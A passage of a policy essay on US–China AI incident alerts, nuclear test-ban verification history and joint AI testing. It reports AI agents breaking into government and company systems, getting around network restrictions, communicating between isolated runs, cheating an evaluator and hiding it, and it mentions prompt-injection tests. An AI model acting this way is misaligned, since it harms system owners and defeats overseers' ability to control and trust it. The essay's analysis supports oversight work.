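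- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would forbid a warship's defences from shooting down an approaching drone without waiting for an order. The second would probably allow it, unless shooting down a drone counts as a major action. The third would let a general approve an offensive in the morning and leave AI to choose every target for the rest of the day. The Lima statement was much narrower than any of these, but it named one decision, and both governments published it.

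### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 illustrates that human involvement does not guarantee a sound decision. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN reported the story on 18 September, and The Intercept retold it ten days later (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*).

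Biddle argues that the technology industry is preoccupied with imaginary disasters while a real one nearly happened "under direct human supervision". The report shows that officers were willing to plan the use of force on the basis of a machine's mistake. It is weaker evidence that war was close, because The Intercept relied on CNN's reporting and boarding a cargo ship does not normally start a war. In 1993 the United States, relying on a false report that people had produced without AI, accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious and remembered the humiliation for decades, but the two countries did not fight.

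The Shenzhen understanding would not have stopped the 2026 plan, since the analyst and the officers were all human. The new channel may not have helped either. Washington would have had to recognise that its report was wrong before it could send a warning, and by then it could have cancelled the operation itself. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have been more useful, but the governments have described a channel for reporting incidents, not for checking intelligence.

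### Following one incident through the channel

The published terms don't define a reportable incident, name the people who will staff the channel, set a deadline in hours or days, or specify what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted most of these gaps two days before the Shenzhen meeting. It also mentions a real incident that can serve as a test case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records.

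Now suppose that an American company's agent does the same thing to a health ministry server in a Chinese province.

1. The company notices. This could take hours or months, depending on how closely it watches its tests. The agreement between the governments says nothing about monitoring.
2. The company tells the US government, or decides not to. Its lawyers may worry about prosecution in either country. OpenAI has publicly called for secure channels to share such threats, so some companies might report voluntarily. A California law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the reports go to the state, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.
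3. An American official decides whether the incident is serious enough. Bessent's original test was whether it amounts to a national security event. One official might dismiss a brief look at hospital statistics, while another might think any break-in to a Chinese government network qualifies.
4. The United States sends an alert. Bessent has said that it should do so swiftly. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but it does not run the country's cyber defences or its armed forces, and nobody has announced which office will send the message.
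5. A Chinese official receives it and has to decide whether to believe it. The intrusion looks the same to the ministry's technicians whether a spy agency or a runaway agent carried it out. The company's logs could settle the matter, but they might also show China how the model works.
6. Both governments respond. The United States might promise to shut the agent down and help to repair the server, and China might promise not to retaliate while it investigates. They have agreed on neither.

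The published terms cover only the fourth step, and they call only for a route for the message. The process could therefore stop at the first step without anyone breaking a promise.

Delay matters because the other side may notice the intrusion first. Suppose, for illustration, that the company takes five days to find the intrusion and two to consult its lawyers, and the government takes one more to check the facts, so the alert goes out on the eighth day. If the ministry's technicians found the agent on the third, Chinese officials have had five days to conclude that it was an attack, and the alert will look like an excuse. An alert that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because a spy would have kept quiet.

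A further problem is that many Chinese companies let anyone download their models. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models, so if someone in Brazil runs a Chinese model and it breaks into an American bank, the US government might expect an alert from the Chinese government, which may know nothing about the incident.

### Whether anyone would answer

The United States and China opened a crisis line between their presidents in 1998, opened another between their defence ministries in 2008, and agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015. These lines have worked worst when tensions between the two countries were high.

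On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Six months earlier, China had suspended several military contacts over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Diplomats kept talking, though, and the two countries' chief diplomats had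 spoken by telephone the day before the balloon was shot down.

Calls meant to reassure the other side have gone better. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and his counterpart took both calls.

In an AI alert, the country whose system had misbehaved would be offering an explanation, as Milley did in his calls, rather than demanding one. The alert could also be written, like messages on the original Moscow hotline, so someone could receive it without first getting a minister's permission to talk. An American warning would therefore probably get through. A quick reply is less likely because, judging by their past behavior, Chinese officials may want instructions from their leaders before they say anything.

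The balloon is a worse precedent for alerts from China to the United States. China said it was a civilian airship blown off course by the wind. If so, it was the kind of accident an alert system is meant for. But the balloon entered American airspace on 28 January, and China explained it publicly only on 3 February, the day after the Pentagon announced it. The US government did not believe the explanation. China may have been slow because the balloon was spying, or because the officials who knew about it had not told the diplomats. The second possibility would also be a problem for AI, where the people who know about an incident may work for a private company.

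At the September summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel. If an AI agent broke into a military network, the incident could fall under both, and the governments have not said which would take precedence.

### Hopes, doubts and the Miami summit

Analysts who welcome the channel mostly value the contact it creates. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the summit's working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). That would help,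 since Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Some experts doubt that much will follow. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

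The fairest standard seems to be Lonergan's, which is whether the channel makes accidents less likely to escalate. She treats it as a confidence-building measure, without enforcement or verification. There is no public record yet of either government sending an alert. In mid-November Bessent still said the two countries were establishing the channel. They had not announced a date for a separate November session of the dialogue either, although the Shenzhen meeting may have been the exchange they had in mind.

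The agreement has at least led to further talks. In two months they expanded from incident alerts to testing methods and, by Bessent's account, military decisions. In Shenzhen the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. But these are all discussions, and the clearest change in conduct over the same period was that the United States tightened its chip controls.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The reported preparations concern tariffs more than AI. The two governments still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce lapses, China could suspend the AI dialogue in protest, as it suspended military talks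 in 2022. An alert line would be most useful if both governments agreed beforehand to keep it open through such disputes, but nothing they have published commits them to that.

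## Joint scientific work on detecting nuclear tests, 1958 to 1996

If the United States alerts China to an AI incident, China has to decide whether to believe it. In a joint investigation, the side that has doubts helps collect the evidence. The longest such effort between rivals was on detecting secret nuclear tests. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists agreed on how to detect them in less than eight weeks, but the agreement broke down within months. A slower effort that began in 1976 eventually supplied much of the monitoring system for a treaty banning all tests.

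### The Conference of Experts

In 1957 the United States suggested that scientists from both sides work out how to police a test ban. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) reports that Khrushchev at first refused because he thought the talks were meant to delay a ban and that technical experts could not solve political problems. Eisenhower insisted that the experts agree first, and in May 1958 Khrushchev gave in.

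The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania to discuss how to detect violations of a possible agreement to stop testing. The Soviet side spent the first two days trying to get a promise that a successful conference would lead to a ban, then dropped the demand. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that he did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance.

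Explosions in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion could be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. The scientists had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier in Nevada in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected Rainier, but changed the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*).

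More data sometimes changed minds. The Soviet scientists calculated from theory how far away posts could detect explosions by sound. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviet side accepted the Western figures with minor changes. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, Scoville adds that a Soviet Nobel laureate once amused the Western scientists by saying that the experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories.

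The hardest decision was how many monitoring posts to build.

| Proposal | Posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 |
| First Western calculation | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed in August | 160–170 on land and about 10 ships | Would recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

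Under the agreed plan, between 20 and 100 events a year of 5 kilotons or more would remain unexplained, and inspectors could visit the sites. Scoville considered these inspections the most important of three Soviet concessions. The Soviet Union also accepted 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with a staff of 30 or more, and occasional debris-collecting flights by Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a ban so that it could test in secret while the West stopped. According to Scoville, every Western representative who discussed the subject had changed his mind by the end.

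Seismology could show what a network would detect, but not how much undetected testing a country could safely tolerate. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who led the Western delegation, tried to find out whether Washington would accept the risk and got no answer. Fisk also suggested a report setting out the strengths and weaknesses of all three networks, but his Soviet counterpart, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, would sign only a report that recommended one. A single recommendation carried more political weight, but it left the diplomats without an alternative if the numbers turned out to be wrong.

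The conference ended on 21 August. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban based on the report and to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did not resume its own. Negotiations began on 31 October, and the pause in testing followed.

### How the agreement came apart

Just before the pause, the United States set off seven more underground explosions. Their seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect. The best method of recognising earthquakes also worked less well than they had thought. It relied on the first movement on each recording, because an explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. In the new data, this movement was often too faint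 to read. American experts concluded that what the Geneva report had said about 5-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how officials decided on 30 December to reopen the question. Some journalists already knew the results, and the officials wanted to tell the Soviet delegation before the press reported them. The American negotiator, James Wadsworth, presented the data on 5 January 1959 and soon asked for a new group of experts. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, refused. He argued that scientists could always discover something new, that negotiations needed a fixed basis, and that the control organisation could deal with the problem once it was set up.

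Both positions were reasonable, since the United States could hardly rely on figures it believed were wrong, and the Soviet Union had made concessions based on them. The 1958 report contained no procedure for correcting it. Wadsworth also presented the problem without a solution, partly because American officials doubted that their own agencies could agree on one. The president's science advisers had ideas, such as putting 100 seismographs at each post instead of ten, which might make weak signals three times as clear.

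Soviet experts finally agreed to discuss the data in November 1959. By then, physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had raised a second problem. They had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion, about 20 times as large as the one at Hiroshima, could look like one of 1 kiloton. The Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would have no effect or might even strengthen the signal.

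In 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe presented a paper in Geneva arguing that setting off a nuclear explosion in an underground cavity could not muffle its signal, but in 1959 he argued that it could. Because Bethe supported a test ban, his change of mind is good evidence that the American side did not invent the theory to prevent a treaty. In 1966 the United States tested the idea with a small nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the signal about 70-fold. The theory was right in principle, though the effect was smaller than predicted.

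The two sides also drew different conclusions from the same recordings. Barth gives the formulas they used to relate the size of an explosion in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give nearly the same magnitude at 20 kilotons, 4.95 and 5.07, but differ more at 1 kiloton, where they give 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly affected estimates of how many earthquakes inspectors might confuse with a small test. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000. The estimates differed partly because the Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km away, which they considered unreliable. The American statistician John Tukey said that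 his profession would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who did this.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his country's, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). The Soviet delegation seems to have had orders not to accept anything that made detection look harder. But Barth found no evidence in the official records that its members disbelieved their own arguments, and the data were consistent with both views. Scientists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the American team, told Congress in 1960 that the uncertainty in the worldwide count was larger than the change caused by the new data.

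With hindsight, the Soviet optimism about the network was partly justified. The network agreed in 1958 was never built, but Console reports that, judging by later networks, it would probably have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 rather than 4, detecting ground movements a tenth as large.

Early in 1960 the United States tried to get around the dispute by proposing a ban on underground tests above a certain seismic magnitude, with joint research to lower the limit. Eisenhower said this would permit "a systematic extension of the ban". The limit discussed was magnitude 4.75, about 13 kilotons by the American formula and 7 by the Soviet one. Because the limit was set in magnitude, the two sides did not have to agree on how to convert it to kilotons, but they would still have needed a common magnitude scale, which they had also argued about. In March the Soviet Union was willing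 to negotiate on this basis, but it also wanted a halt to smaller tests, and the two sides disagreed about the terms. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, this disagreement and the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union on 1 May prevented a breakthrough. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts kept meeting occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. In July 1976 the committee of governments that negotiated disarmament in Geneva, later called the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its job was to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, including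 stations, communication links and data centres. The Soviet Union did not attend the first session but soon joined. Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions.

The Group started with what was technically possible. Analysts at each station measured the time and strength of every signal by hand, and national centres sent the results by telex over weather services' existing links. Full recordings contained far more data, so countries would supply them only on request. The Group then tested its designs in three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes, so that no country had to explode a bomb or reveal anything about one.

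| Trial | Dates | Countries | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 37 | Short reports of each signal |
| Second | 22 April–9 June 1991 | 34 | Full recordings as well as short reports, from 60 stations |
| Third | January 1995–February 2000 | More than 40 | A single international data centre, with a planned network of 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations |

In the second trial, data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the same signals and then compared their lists of events. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the Group acknowledged that all four centres had found only about 40% of the events in the final lists. More than half the reported signals matched no known event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many European quarry blasts but had poor coverage of Africa and South America.

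Under a treaty in force, such results might have led one government to accuse another of cheating because of a gap in the network. Because this was a trial, they only showed what needed fixing. For the third trial, the Group replaced the four centres with one.

The Group avoided the question that had divided the experts in 1959, which was how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. In 1991, after 15 years of work, it wrote that it had not yet addressed the question, although it called the subject crucial for governments. Avoiding it probably helped the Group survive some of the worst years of the Cold War. It also meant governments would have to interpret the data themselves.

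### Measuring each other's explosions

Between 1986 and 1990, American and Soviet scientists took instruments to each other's test sites. By then the dispute was about a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it, though both said they were observing the limit. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many American seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of Soviet tests. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of a seismic wave than the rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger than one of the same size in Nevada.

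In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American university scientists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. The US government had no part in the project. The Soviet government had suspended its tests, and when it resumed them in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each explosion. The stations therefore could not directly settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. They did collect data on how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and they showed that the Soviet government would now accept foreign instruments near a site it had always kept closed.

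The two governments then organised the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the wave moved. Both sides also recorded the explosions on distant seismographs, so they could compare the two methods on the same events. The results supported the seismologists' view of the rock.

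On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion at the test site and use seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The treaty had little direct effect on Soviet testing, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October.

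### What the 1996 treaty took from the science

In January 1994, governments began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and it opened for signature in September 1996. The third trial was running during most of the talks, so the negotiators could base the seismic part of the system on a working prototype. They chose a network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, much like the one the Group had planned. They also included three other methods from the 1958 report, which detect sound in the air, sound in the ocean and radioactive particles.

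Some of the same people built the system. Frode Ringdal of Norway was the Group's scientific secretary at its first meeting in 1976. According to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, he led a task on verification for the treaty's preparatory commission from 1997 to 2016. He also organised an effort by specialists from about 20 countries to make the network's location estimates more accurate. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than 1 kiloton.

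However, the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. India refused to sign because the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date, an objection that better detection could not resolve. When the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, some opponents argued that a country could hide small tests in cavities, a problem Bethe and his colleagues had raised 40 years earlier. Others worried that American weapons would become unreliable without testing.

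### How joint investigation works

The successful projects addressed narrower questions than the failed one. The experts of 1958 had to recommend a system that was good enough, which required a judgement about acceptable risk that their governments had not made. The Group worked on how to exchange data, and the Joint Verification Experiment was designed to measure the size of two explosions. A similarly narrow question about AI would be whether inspectors can detect a large training run, rather than whether AI will escape human control.

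Shared instruments matter because people discount evidence that a rival could have distorted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instrument gives a certain reading in 90% of cases when a country has tested secretly and in 9% when it has not. Someone who put the chance of a secret test at 10% should raise it to 53% after seeing this reading. But if they think there is a 50% chance that the instrument's operators would have reported it regardless, they should raise it only to 16%. In 1959 the Soviet scientists rejected American data partly because the seismographs differed from those specified the year before. Fisk answered that no existing instrument, Soviet or American, met the specification. In 1988 each side brought its own equipment to the other's explosion, so nobody could make that objection.

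Repeated trials let scientists find mistakes before much depends on the result. They also give countries time to train their own experts, who can explain the findings to a government that would not trust foreign scientists.

Finally, scientists need a rule for handling new data. Tsarapkin was right that a treaty cannot be renegotiated after every experiment, but leaving the 1958 findings unchanged meant relying on data from a single explosion. The 1960 proposal would have lowered the limit as methods improved. The 1996 treaty has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its monitoring rules. A change takes effect if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The ozone treaty's regular assessments serve a similar purpose.

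This work mainly raised r in the earlier inequality, the share of the danger that an agreement removes, because a ban is worth more if cheating is hard. It did much less to change what governments thought they would lose by giving up tests. Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War also had a lot to do with when the later successes came. Willing governments made the 1988 experiment possible, and the scientists then gave those governments a verification method they could defend at home.

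### Research as a way to postpone decisions

Khrushchev's original complaint that technical talks would delay a ban had some basis. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the 1959 talks could serve American officials as "an excuse for avoiding decisions" about how much risk to accept. Supporters of a full ban could back the talks because they hoped the scientists would find a solution, while opponents could back them because they expected the scientists to disagree, which would justify a partial ban or an end to the negotiations. In 1962 Italy and Britain suggested more meetings of experts, which the Soviet Union quickly refused. Jacobson and Stein think these proposals were meant partly to embarrass Moscow but also reflected a sincere belief that there must be an objective answer.

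The same criticism applies to the Group of Scientific Experts. It worked for more than 17 years before governments began negotiating the treaty it was preparing for, and the nuclear powers carried out hundreds of underground tests in that time. During the 1980s the Reagan administration held that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Better seismographs would not have changed that policy, so the research could not have led to a ban in those years.

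Stopping the research would not have produced a treaty either. When governments wanted one, they completed the text in under three years, and they would probably have needed longer without a tested detection network. The delay in 1959 was worse because the scientists' disagreement became a reason not to decide. Governments could make this less likely by announcing before an investigation what they would do after each possible result.

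## Joint testing and investigation of AI systems

Researchers who test AI models have no standard unit like the kilotons used to measure nuclear explosions, and two teams can get different scores from the same model by wording a question differently. A group of government institutes from several countries has been learning to handle this problem since late 2024. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a study of a break-in by AI agents, apparently the first international assessment of a real incident of this kind. China does not belong to the group of institutes, so governments have mostly practised joint testing with countries they already trust.

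### Three rounds of joint tests

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, according to UK AISI, the British member. Shortly before the first meeting, three of the institutes tried joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores they obtained for the model on two public tests.

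| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The gap in mathematics was an accident. When the teams compared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. The gap in reading came from deliberate choices. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. Neither approach is wrong, but if a treaty had restricted models that scored above 80%, the American team's result would have put this model over the limit and the British team's result would have put it under. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance to avoid such differences.

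In the second round, Vij, Chua and colleagues tested two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against prompts designed to trick the model.

The third round dealt with agents. The network published it in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents simulated tools and tasks involving fraud or private data. On average, one behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it bungled a harmless task. Both agents resisted malicious instructions hidden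 in their material better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspected this was because the agents had trouble following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The testers also used AI models to judge the agents. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with human assessors on 15% to 36% of tasks, usually because it was more lenient. The judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, one task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The published report is also inconsistent about which of two models did worse when the testers made its answers more random, naming one in the detailed results and the other in the conclusions.

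Mistakes like these are useful in a rehearsal, as they were for the seismologists, but could cause a serious quarrel if a treaty depended on the results. However, the United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third round, although the third used American testing software.

### A new name and a shared research agenda

In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) notes that the new name omits the word "safety".

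The network's work changed less than its name, because the earlier rounds of testing had already been about how to measure AI systems rather than how much risk to accept. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), for example, followed up the third round by testing whether agents leak private data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. A name without "safety" may suit an American administration that dislikes the word, but it does not make Chinese membership more likely, since CAISI, the American member, included the aim to "counter authoritarian influence" in its account of the network's December meeting.

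Researchers have found it easier to work across that divide. In April 2025 more than 100 of them, including people from American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The participants did not have to agree on the chance of catastrophe, since people who fear extinction and people who fear faulty products both want better tests. They also identified research that competitors would gain from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. A companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to audit and interrupt the agents. But a list of priorities does not oblige anyone to fund the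 research or do it together.

### The UN panel's brief on a real incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September.

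The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an outside investigation. It does not list direct access to OpenAI's models or records among its sources, so the quality of the outside investigation matters a great deal. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to an extract posted by Pacifici (2026). They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was less useful to readers because it was heavily redacted.

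The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two interpretations of the incident. One is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and then hide it. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These factors closely match the three conditions for loss of control in the February safety report that Bengio also led.

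The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen, and it made no recommendations. It found that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. A sceptic can accept this and still blame poor security for the incident. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* reports that many observers thought the company was trying to shift blame from its executives and engineers to its AI.

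Four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties give anyone who already distrusts the panel a reason to discount its findings, although they don't make the findings wrong, and the findings were unflattering to OpenAI. This is a good argument for including sceptics in the next investigation from the start.

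### What rivals could study safely

Rivals may refuse to investigate AI systems together because they fear giving away an advantage. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four dangers of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then compare four areas of research.

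| Area | Example | Main concern | Bucknall and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push for standards that favour them | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A rival could use them to build more capable AI, or tamper with them | Harder |
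| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | Testers may reveal how to get the most out of a model, or details of national defences | Harder |

The risks of cooperation vary widely within each area. A test of whether a model gives biased answers reveals little of military value, but a test of its hacking ability might reveal more. Bucknall and colleagues also looked only at the risks, so the easiest subjects to cooperate on are not necessarily the most useful. There is some precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

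By this analysis, exchanging testing methods, as Bessent expects the United States and China to do, would be one of the harder places to start. Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident would be easier, and the two countries need one for their new alert channel.

Verification may be safe to study but difficult to achieve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No equivalent measurement can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. Counting chips is closer to counting missiles, so a joint project could reasonably begin with chips.

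### A study for sceptics and worried experts

Verification research would help governments enforce an agreement, but not decide whether they need one. To inform that decision, sceptics and worried experts would have to investigate a question that matters to both groups. The panel's two interpretations of the OpenAI incident suggest such a question, and the following design illustrates one way to investigate it.

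1. The question. When agents break rules, is the cause mainly weak security and unclear instructions, or goals that they learned in training?
2. Predictions. Before any testing, each side writes down what would change its mind. Sceptics might agree to raise their estimate of the risk if agents with clear instructions and good security still knowingly broke rules and hid it, and if more capable agents did so more often. Worried experts might agree to lower theirs if such behaviour almost disappeared under those conditions and did not return in more capable agents.
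3. Methods. Both sides choose the tasks, register the scoring rules, and run the same tests separately. People from both camps read a sample of the records without knowing which model produced them. AI judges may help, but they do not have the last word.
4. Access. The study begins with models that anyone can download. Developers then let a mixed team test their unreleased models on company premises and read the full records, including those of real incidents.
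5. Publication. The team publishes within 60 days whatever the result. A developer may remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but the team states what kind of material is missing and whether it affected the conclusions. Members who disagree publish their reasons in the same document.

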